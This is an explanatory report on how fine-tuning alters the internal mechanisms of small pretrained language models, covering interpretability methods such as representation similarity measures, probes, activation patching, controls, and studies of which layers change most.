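# How fine-tuning alters the internal mechanisms of small pretrained language models

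## Fine-tuning, and the internal structure it acts on

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been pretrained. Pretraining uses a very large, general body of text and produces a base model, which predicts how a text continues. Fine-tuning then trains this model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as film reviews with their ratings or questions with good answers. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also includes a lower learning rate in its definition, often between a tenth and a thousandth of the pretraining value. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The fine-tuned model therefore starts as an exact copy of the base model and tends to stay near it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*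 (2025) cites earlier measurements in which the two models' weights were very close. Their behaviour can still differ a great deal. A base model continues text, while its fine-tuned copy may answer questions and refuse some of them.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behaviour by the computations inside the network, and they have found a good deal of structure in base models. *Diff Mining* (2026) defines model diffing, a branch of the field, as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change during fine-tuning. If the structure survives, an analysis of a base model stays valid for its fine-tuned copies; otherwise, researchers have to repeat the analysis for each copy. These changes also bear on whether training that seems to remove a behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions, has removed it or only hidden it. A hidden behaviour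 may return after a little more training.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, and a small one is enough to show their parts. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (weights). Suppose its input is the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi plays the sport of".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take it as six tokens here, one per word, although a real tokenizer may split the names. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers follow. Each layer holds twelve attention heads and one MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feedforward network), and each of these reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. With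 normalisation steps left out, layer ℓ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, "of", a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from its own position and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of value vectors from the same positions. If most of the weight falls on "Messi", the head copies information from the stream at "Messi" into the stream at "of". An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to 768. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues,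 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which each of the 3,072 neurons detects some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it detects the pattern.

In a simplified account of the prediction, early attention heads copy information about "Lionel" to the position of "Messi". MLP layers at that position add information about the player that is stored in their weights, including his sport, football. A later head copies this to the last position, "of". After the twelfth layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score (a logit) for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If this works, "football" ranks near the top. In a real model, many more components contribute to the prediction.

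Because every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The unembedding is linear, so a researcher can compute how much each component contributed directly to the score for "football". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this additive structure that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Changes that fine-tuning makes to an early layer can therefore affect later layers only through the stream.

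### Kinds of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. For very large models this is expensive, since each new task needs its own complete copy, and *LoRA*, the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, proposed a cheaper way. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 1,000,000 numbers. At rank 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so LoRA adjusts only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. But because A reduces the input to eight numbers before B maps them back to 1,000, the change in the output always lies within eight dimensions. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes have low rank anyway.

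LoRA's restriction on weight updates often does not reduce performance. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched the final performance of full fine-tuning at dataset sizes typical of post-training, provided that a few details were right. But the two methods change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the leading singular vectors of weight matrices, roughly the directions along which a matrix acts most strongly, before and after training. LoRA introduced new leading vectors unlike any in the original matrix ("intruder dimensions"), while full fine-tuning did not. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, LoRA at rank 2,048 did not produce them either. Equal test scores are therefore poor evidence that two fine-tuned models are alike internally, and a result on LoRA-tuned models needs checking before it is extended to full fine-tuning.

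Methods also differ in the signal they train on. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers and raises the probability of each of their tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of method seems to affect how much of the model's internal structure survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), at the point of best performance on the new task, RL had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than SFT. Developers usually apply several of these methods in a row before releasing an "instruct" or "chat" model, so comparing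 the released model with its base model can show that they differ, but seldom which stage of training is responsible.

### Circuits, directions and bottlenecks

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLP layers, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats the model's whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph, and it succeeds as an explanation if it recovers the model's performance on a set of prompts that exercise the behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "Messi scored. Then Messi", the earlier head marks each position with the token that came before it. At the second "Messi", the later head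 attends to the position marked "Messi", which holds "scored", and raises the probability of that word. Heads are convenient units for such descriptions, though perhaps not the natural ones, since a single head, like a single neuron, can respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

This is one reason researchers also look for directions. A direction is a vector in the space of activations (the values a network computes for a given input, as opposed to its weights) along which activations vary with one concept or behaviour. If φ is a direction of length one and h is an activation vector, the projection φᵀh is a number that measures how strongly the concept is active. For example, adding a certain direction to the residual stream makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request, and subtracting it makes refusal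 less likely. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that some concepts do not seem to lie along straight lines.

A bottleneck is a small part of the network that much of the computation depends on, whether a weight, a dimension, a layer, a head or a token position. Some bottlenecks affect every input. In many models, the first token of a text receives much of the attention despite carrying no relevant content (an attention sink). These models also have a few activation values that are far larger than all the others and nearly the same for any text. Removing those values damages predictions on all kinds of text.

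Other bottlenecks serve a single task. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models of 3 to 4 billion parameters prompts that contained a falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They measured the share of answers that followed the prompt rather than the fact stored in the weights. Suppressing five attention heads in the base models cut that share by 31 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 83 in Gemma-3-4B. Suppressing five randomly chosen heads from the late layers had almost no effect.

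Fine-tuning should affect the two kinds differently. Damage to a bottleneck that every input passes through raises the error on every training example, whatever the task, so training tends to preserve the bottleneck. Five heads that settle conflicts between prompt and memory are less protected, because damage to them need not raise the error on every example.

### What can happen to a mechanism

A test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish whether a mechanism is present, whether the model uses it, and how strongly. Jain and colleagues compiled a program into a transformer so that it counted how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could answer every example correctly by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Across their experiments, a simple linear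 readout could often still recover the old answer from the activations, and pruning a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back, even when the outputs alone suggested that the network had replaced one skill with another. They call the thin layer of changes that fine-tuning adds to the old mechanism a wrapper.

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that some piece of information is there, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. A mechanism that is in use can also vary in strength. Pandere and colleagues found largely the same late heads at work before and after instruction tuning, but the share of answers that followed a short false statement in the prompt fell from between 65 and 87 percent to between 22 and 37 percent. The mechanism was in use in both versions, but the balance between prompt and memory changed. Fine-tuning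 may also change when a mechanism is used. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) states this hypothesis about step-by-step reasoning in its title.

With these questions apart, five outcomes of fine-tuning become distinguishable.

| Outcome | What happens | What observation would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The same components do the same work with about the same effect | Disabling them does similar damage in both models, and swapping their activations between the models changes little |
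| Strengthened | The same components do the same work with a larger effect | Their activations from the fine-tuned model, copied into the base model, improve its performance |
| Moved | Other components take over the work | Disabling the old components no longer hurts, while disabling components that mattered little before does |
| Bypassed | The old components still compute their result, but the output no longer depends on it | A probe still finds the result, disabling the components changes little, and brief retraining restores the behaviour |
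| Created | A component or direction does work that nothing did in the base model | An intervention on it changes the fine-tuned model's behaviour and has no comparable effect in the base model |

Whether a circuit counts as "preserved" or "moved" depends on a convention. Pandere and colleagues listed the most important heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. They decided in advance that a score above 0.6 would mean the heads were the same and a score below 0.3 would mean the circuit was new. A circuit can also keep its heads while the connections between them change, so the result depends partly on whether one compares heads or connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) followed circuits through training in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B and found that those made of attention heads moved readily, while those made of MLP layers hardly changed.

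Jain and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning deletes capabilities rather than bypassing them, but they rarely found deletion. They tested for it by measuring how quickly a capability returned with further training. A capability that returns after a few training steps was probably still there, whereas a deleted one would take about as long to relearn as it took to learn the first time.

"Created" is the hardest outcome to establish, because failing to find a structure in the base model does not prove it was absent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) isolated directions that cause narrowly trained behaviours, such as belief in an invented fact, in models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. This causal evidence does not show whether fine-tuning created those directions or reused ones already in the base model.

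### Why researchers study small models

In this report, "small" means up to about 3 billion parameters; models of 7 billion or more serve as comparison. The obvious reason to study small models is cost. A single fine-tuning run is weak evidence of what is typical, since the result may depend on the data, the training objective or the random seed. Small models make it affordable to repeat the experiment many times. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), by one researcher without an institutional affiliation, reports 240 runs on 15 models. Of these runs, 226 used nine models of at most 350 million parameters, and only 14 used the six models between 1.3 and 6.9 billion.

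Openness matters as much, because interpretability work needs a model's weights and can't rely on its answers alone. Developers have published the weights of many small base models, often with fine-tuned versions beside them. For *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, for example, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) could fully fine-tune GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B themselves, with Llama-2-7B as a larger case, and inspect every layer of the resulting models.

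Small models also allow exhaustive tests. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another run and checks whether the output changes to match. GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, so a single graphics card is enough to patch each of them in turn over hundreds of prompts. But the models Pandere and colleagues studied have between 87,000 and 390,000 connections between components, so the team scored them all with a gradient-based estimate instead of patching them one at a time.

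How far these results extend to larger models is an open empirical question. Barez and colleagues find support for the view that similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models of different sizes, but rather less support for the stronger claim that internal representations converge.

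## How a base model and its fine-tuned copy are compared

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small base model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and wants to know how its handling of sentiment changed. She has both sets of weights, so she can run any text through either model. She could measure how far the activations moved, look for information about sentiment in them, or intervene on them to see which ones the output depends on. These methods can lead to different conclusions. For example, activations may change a lot without affecting the output.

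### Measures of change

Attention patterns are fairly easy to compare, because row i of a pattern, the attention weights of a head at token i, is a probability distribution. Li and colleagues compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model's row and the fine-tuned model's row, and average it over the d tokens of a text:

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j\le i} A^{\text{base}}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{A^{\text{base}}_{ij}}{A^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}}$$

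The KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned attention rows is averaged over test texts and over the heads of a layer. Suppose a base head divides its attention 0.9 to "tedious" and 0.1 to "film", and the fine-tuned head gives each word 0.5. The divergence for this row is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical rows give zero. There is no upper limit, so a few rows in which the fine-tuned head has almost stopped attending to some token can dominate the average. KL divergence also doesn't measure what the head copies. If two tokens have nearly the same value vector, attention can shift from one to the other with almost no effect on the head's output. Fine-tuning can also change the value weights, and so the output, without changing the attention pattern.

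To compare the activations themselves, researchers run the same n texts through both models and stack the vectors from one layer into two matrices, X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned one, with a row per text. Billa used 290 texts, averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, and repeated this at seven depths. He subtracted the column means and scaled each matrix to a Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) of one. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation R of Y onto X:

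$$\Delta_P=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F=\sqrt{2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 if the two sets of activations are the same up to rotation, and √2 if they are essentially uncorrelated.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), as proposed by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, works from pairs of texts instead. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product between every two texts in the base model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine between these two tables of similarities, which simplifies to

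$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

A CKA value of 1 means that the tables agree up to scale. Studies of fine-tuning usually report 1 − CKA as the amount of change.

Both measures ignore rotation. This is reasonable when comparing networks trained from different random starts, because their axes have no common meaning. But a fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's axes, and its later layers depend on how information is arranged along them. If fine-tuning rotated all of a layer's activations by 90 degrees, both measures would show no change, even though the later layers would also have to change for the model to keep working.

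CKA can also miss changes that matter. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes it as a comparison of principal components (the orthogonal directions of greatest variance) weighted by how much variance each explains, so a few large components can determine the result. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA on BERT base, a text encoder with about 110 million parameters. They deleted principal components of the last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components to reach that threshold. By then the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the remainder had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance was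 more sensitive, but it still reached the threshold only after they had deleted about 85% of the components and accuracy had fallen to 70%.

A low CKA is also ambiguous, because two networks can score low even when they represent the same content. Networks seem to encode more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved that CKA then depends on both which features two networks represent and how each network arranges them in its dimensions. If two networks encode the same n features in m dimensions in unrelated ways, the score is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 768 dimensions and 7,680 features, it would be about 0.1 even though the features are identical. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that support exactly the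 same function while their CKA tends to zero. I think this is less of a concern for studies of fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's encoding. However, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual estimator inflates similarity when there are few texts, so scores from studies with different numbers of texts are not directly comparable.

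### Measures of content

Training a linear probe for sentiment leaves the model itself fixed and finds a vector w and a number b that best predict the labels of a set of reviews from the model's activations h:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy on new reviews shows how well a linear readout can recover sentiment from that layer. Training a separate probe on each model tests whether the information is still present after fine-tuning. Applying the base model's probe to the fine-tuned model's activations, without retraining, tests whether the information is still encoded in the same way. If the new probe succeeds and the base model's probe fails, the information is probably still present but encoded differently.

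A probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream both track sentiment, but later layers read only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would classify reviews well, but setting that coordinate to zero would not change any prediction. This is because training fits the probe's weights w to the labels without using the weights of later layers. In a real residual stream, many coordinates will correlate with sentiment merely because the input contains a word such as "tedious".

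A quantity can predict a model's behaviour without controlling it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". A model's confidence before the hint predicted to some extent whether it would change its answer, but steering the activations to raise confidence did not consistently make it keep the correct one. A linear probe may also fail to find information that is present, because the information may be in a form that no linear readout can recover.

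The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer ℓ, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Li and colleagues used the lens to score every layer of the base and fine-tuned models, with accuracy as the metric for sentiment and other metrics for translation and question answering. On a hostile review, for example, layer 8 of 12 counts as correct if "negative" outranks "positive" after that layer.

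A lens score may improve after fine-tuning because the layer holds more information about sentiment, or because it represents the same information in a direction closer to the answer words' unembedding vectors. Training a model to answer with "positive" or "negative" encourages the second change. Full fine-tuning can also alter the unembedding matrix, in which case the lens itself differs between the two models. Li and colleagues describe their lens results as "output-mediated" and add a measure of change that does not use the output head.

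### Comparing directions

The simplest way to find a direction for sentiment is to take the average activation over positive reviews, at one layer and token position, and subtract the average over negative reviews:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{positive}}-\bar h_{\text{negative}}$$

This is a difference-in-means direction. Its length is the distance between the two averages. A researcher who computes it in both models, from the same reviews, can compare the results by length and by cosine:

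$$\cos(d_{\text{base}},d_{\text{tuned}})=\frac{d_{\text{base}}\cdot d_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert\,\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

Suppose a residual stream has only three dimensions and the base model's sentiment direction is (2, 0, 0). Fine-tuning might produce any of the following.

| Fine-tuned direction | Cosine with base | Length (base: 2) | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
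| (4, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | Strengthened: same axis, twice the separation |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4/(2 × 2.83) = 0.71 | 2.83 | Partly moved: the old part is intact, with a new part of equal size |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | Moved or created: nothing remains on the old axis |

Cosine similarity alone cannot settle any of these cases because it ignores length. It is 1 both for (4, 0, 0) and for a direction that did not change. A change in length can also mislead, because each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. If d and every activation doubled in size, the normalised input to later layers would be the same.

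A cosine of 1 also doesn't show that the later layers still use the direction, since fine-tuning may have bypassed it and left it in place. With (0, 2, 0), the cosine doesn't show whether the base model already used the second axis, perhaps for other kinds of reviews or at another token position. If it did, "created" would be wrong. The averages also reflect every other difference between the two sets of reviews, so if the positive ones happen to be longer, d is partly a direction for length.

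Adding the fine-tuned direction to the base model's residual stream can distinguish between some of these interpretations. If the base model's answers shift towards "positive", its later layers were able to use that direction before fine-tuning. If they do not shift, but the same addition does shift the fine-tuned model's answers, the case that fine-tuning created the direction is much stronger.

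### Measures of cause

Activation patching applies the same idea to any part of the network by copying activations from one run into another. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

It takes three runs. The clean run uses "a sometimes charming film" and the corrupted run uses "a sometimes tedious film". The researcher records the logit difference in each, here the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". The third run repeats the corrupted input, but with the output of one attention head, say, replaced by its output from the clean run. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, then

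$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{3-(-1)}{4-(-1)}=0.8$$

The head's output alone restored 80% of the difference between the two reviews. The sentences should align token for token, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, built their prompt pairs this way for Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They report the flip rate instead of recovery. The flip rate is the share of items on which the patch changes the answer to that of the other prompt. It is coarser than recovery, because a patch that moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 recovers 18% but does not change the answer.

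Recovery can mislead in comparisons between two models because it divides by each model's own gap. Suppose the same patch in the fine-tuned model gives 12, −3 and 9. Recovery is again 0.8, which suggests that the mechanism was preserved, but the patch now moves the logit difference by 12 instead of 4. Distinguishing a preserved mechanism from a strengthened one also requires the raw effects.

*PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but redundancy can also leave the output unchanged. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect. If the model needs both heads (an AND gate), restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one removes the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability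 for AI Safety* (2024) uses such gates to show that the direction of patching matters. So if fine-tuning adds a second head that does the same work as the old one, disabling the old head may have no effect in the fine-tuned model, which is easy to mistake for a bypass.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the conclusions drawn about a model. Some corruption methods seem to push the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, which reveals little about how it normally works. Li and colleagues replaced sentiment words with a mask placeholder, then tried three other fillers on GPT-2 Small. The connection rankings from these fillers were close but not identical to the original ranking, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.72.

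Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a gradient-based estimate that scores every connection from only two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component u to component v, Li and colleagues compute

$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\;\mathbb{E}_x\left\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\;\Delta a_v\right\rangle\right|$$

Δa is the difference that corrupting u makes to the input of v, and the gradient measures how sensitive the logit difference 𝓛 is to that input. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and Δa is (2, 0.5), their dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so corrupting the connection should lower the logit difference by about 0.5.

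This is a linear approximation, and it is poor where the network is strongly nonlinear. An attention head that gives 99% of its attention to one word has a gradient near zero because small changes barely affect its softmax, but replacing the word could redirect its attention completely. The formula also averages before taking the absolute value, so a connection that helps on half the reviews and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. EAP is best used to shortlist connections, which actual patching then has to confirm.

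### Putting parts of one model into the other

All the tools described so far examine each model separately. Because a fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base, a researcher can also run both on the same input and copy activations or weights from one to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes transferring activations, which shows where information that matters to a behaviour takes effect during a run, from transferring weights, which is meant to find the parameters that produce the behaviour.

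An activation transfer that copies the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream into the base model at layer ℓ, at every position, in effect runs the fine-tuned model up to that layer and the base model from there on. Transfers at later layers use more of the fine-tuned model, so the effect will tend to grow with depth wherever the mechanism is. Transfers of single heads or MLP outputs are more informative about its location.

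Attention patterns can move on their own. Gupta and colleagues ran two successive checkpoints of the same model on the same prompts, and in six middle layers gave each one the attention patterns of the other. Everything else, including the value vectors, came from the receiving model. They measured how much of the difference in behaviour the swap carried over:

$$M=\frac{\text{swapped}-\text{receiver}}{\text{donor}-\text{receiver}}$$

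At M = 1, the receiver behaves like the donor. A high M means the two models differ mostly in which positions those layers attend to, rather than in what the layers copy from those positions.

In a weight transfer, the researcher overwrites selected weights of one model with those of the other. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for a few heads into an aligned model, and its behaviour barely changed. They conclude only that these weights do not account for the difference between the models. The copied heads still receive input from the aligned model's other layers, which fine-tuning may have changed. A null result like this also needs a positive control, a transfer of the same type that does change behaviour. For this, they copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model, and the base model's behaviour changed.

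Any transfer between the two models can fail because the transferred part is incompatible with the model that receives it. If fine-tuning moved sentiment from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) and adapted the later layers to match, the fine-tuned activations would still contain the sentiment information but have no effect in the base model, because its later layers still read the first axis.

### Controls

Almost any interference with a network does some damage, so a claim about particular heads or directions needs a comparison with random ones. When Li and colleagues corrupted the 400 top-ranked connections of GPT-2 Small on a sentiment task, performance fell by 85%, but corrupting 400 random connections also lowered it by 61%, averaged over 20 draws. Random heads should come from similar layers, and random directions should have the same length as the real one. Two random directions in 768 dimensions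 typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.2 is well above that baseline. Activations do not fill the space evenly, though, so a direction computed from shuffled labels is a fairer baseline than pure noise.

Random sets of layers can contain the mechanism by accident. In one 8-billion-parameter model, some of Gupta and colleagues' random sets moved 63 to 74% of the difference in behaviour, about as much as the layers under study. Those sets happened to include a layer with an important head. When the team drew 20 new sets that avoided all the layers known to matter, each moved less than 30%.

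A second fine-tuning run with another random seed shows which changes are repeatable. Suppose one run gives the direction (2, 2, 0) and another gives (2, 0, 2). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the base model's direction and 0.5 with the other run's. The part they share, (2, 0, 0), lies along the base model's direction, and the new part depends on the seed. Ding and colleagues also used the distance between models trained with different seeds as a scale for measures such as CKA. Billa repeated his standard runs with three seeds for two of his models.

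Prompt format can distort the comparison. A chat template marks the user's and the assistant's turns with tokens that many base models have hardly seen, and four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested rarely answered correctly in this format. When they ran both versions in chat format, alignment seemed to make four models more prone to follow misleading hints. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four. Giving each version the format that suits it best also distorts the comparison, because the different inputs themselves change the activations.

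Finally, the two models should be compared on items that both answer correctly. If the base model gets 60% of the reviews right and the fine-tuned one 90%, patching results over all reviews mix a change in mechanism with a change in skill. Both models will be right on the same 50 to 60% of the reviews, and they can be compared fairly on those. This leaves out every review that only the fine-tuned model gets right, where a newly created mechanism would be most likely to show up, so those reviews are worth reporting separately.

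## Which layers change most, and whether those layers matter to the task

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues observed that fine-tuning changed BERT's later layers more than its earlier ones. In 2021, Durrani and colleagues probed three pretrained transformers and found that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers before fine-tuning but was mostly in the lower layers afterwards.

Billa tested whether later layers also change more in other models, and why. His 15 models range from BERT-base to Pythia-6.9B. Most are transformers, but two small ones, Mamba-130M and RWKV-4-169M, use a running state instead of attention. He trained the models on Wikipedia sentences with several objectives. Some were similar to pretraining, such as predicting the next token or a masked span. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, are "contrastive" objectives, which train a model to produce useful vectors for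 whole sentences. None of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the results apply better to continued training on general text than to training a chat model.

### Change grows towards the output

Billa measured the change in activations at seven depths d, from 10% to 100% of the way through the layers, and fitted a straight line to the seven values:

$$\Delta(d)=\alpha d+\beta$$

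A positive slope α means that change tends to grow towards the output. Training GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) on next-token prediction produced a Procrustes distance of 0.08 at the first depth and 0.80 at the last, with a slope of 0.51. Of 190 runs with standard training methods, including LoRA and partly frozen models, 189 had a positive slope. The exception was nearly flat, at −0.03.

An earlier layer can change more than the last one even when the slope is positive. In Pythia-160M, full fine-tuning with SimCSE gave a distance of 0.13 at the first depth, 1.18 at 40% of the depth and 0.57 at the last layer, yet the fitted slope was 0.42. With LoRA, the same model and objective gave distances below 0.12 everywhere except the last layer, where the distance was 0.48. So the training method can determine which layer changes most, even when both methods give a positive slope.

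Models also differ in how much of the change falls in the last layer. Measured by CKA, the last layer accounted for 41% of the change summed over the seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M and 98% in GPT-2 medium (Billa's introduction gives 42% for BERT-base and 99% for GPT-2). CKA exaggerates this contrast because, for small changes, 1 − CKA shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, so slightly changed layers look almost untouched. Measured by Procrustes distance in one ordinary run of each model, the last layer's share was 27% in BERT-base and 62% in GPT-2 medium. The models still differ by this measure, but it shows that GPT-2's earlier layers changed too.

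In eight of nine models, slopes were steeper for objectives further from pretraining. Billa estimated this distance before any training by comparing the gradients that two objectives produce at the last layer.

### Equalising the updates

The simplest explanation for the slope is the gradient. Training computes the error at the output and passes it back through the network, so later layers may change more just because they receive larger updates. Billa's "equal-step" control removes this difference. After each training step, it rescales the update ΔW of every layer ℓ to the same fraction τ of the size of that layer's weights:

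$$\Delta W_\ell \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell,\qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Suppose an early and a late layer both have weights of norm 50, and their updates have norms of 0.01 and 0.2. The control rescales both updates to a norm of 0.05 without changing their directions, so the early update grows fivefold and the late update shrinks to a quarter of its size. If the slope came only from late updates being larger, it should disappear.

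The outcome depended partly on how a model arranges its layers. In a sequential block, such as those of GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the residual stream after the attention heads have added to it. In a parallel block, both read the same vector and add their outputs together:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The table gives Billa's slopes under standard training and then under the equal-step control.

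| Model | Blocks | Token prediction | Span prediction | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
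| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The slope remained in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks, or 3 of 8 if Pythia's 0.02 counts. Unequal updates therefore can't be the only cause of the pattern in GPT-2, but they may account for most of it in Pythia-160M.

The difference between block types did not hold at larger sizes. On next-token prediction, the equal-step slope fell from 0.30 in OPT-125M to 0.10 in OPT-1.3B, and rose from zero in Pythia-160M to 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B. Billa describes this as a narrowing, though the order of the two families also reversed. Each larger model was run only once, so the safest conclusion is only that the results at 125 to 350 million parameters don't carry over to models with 1 billion.

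The control itself may cause some of the collapses. Billa notes that contrastive objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers of these decoders, so the control enlarges updates that are mostly noise. In OPT-125M with SimCSE, it raised the change at the first depth from 0.01 to 1.19, out of a maximum of 1.41, so that run no longer resembles the one it was meant to explain. He chose τ to keep the total change close to that of standard training, but for Pythia-160M on next-token prediction, the distances in his tables add up to about five times the standard total.

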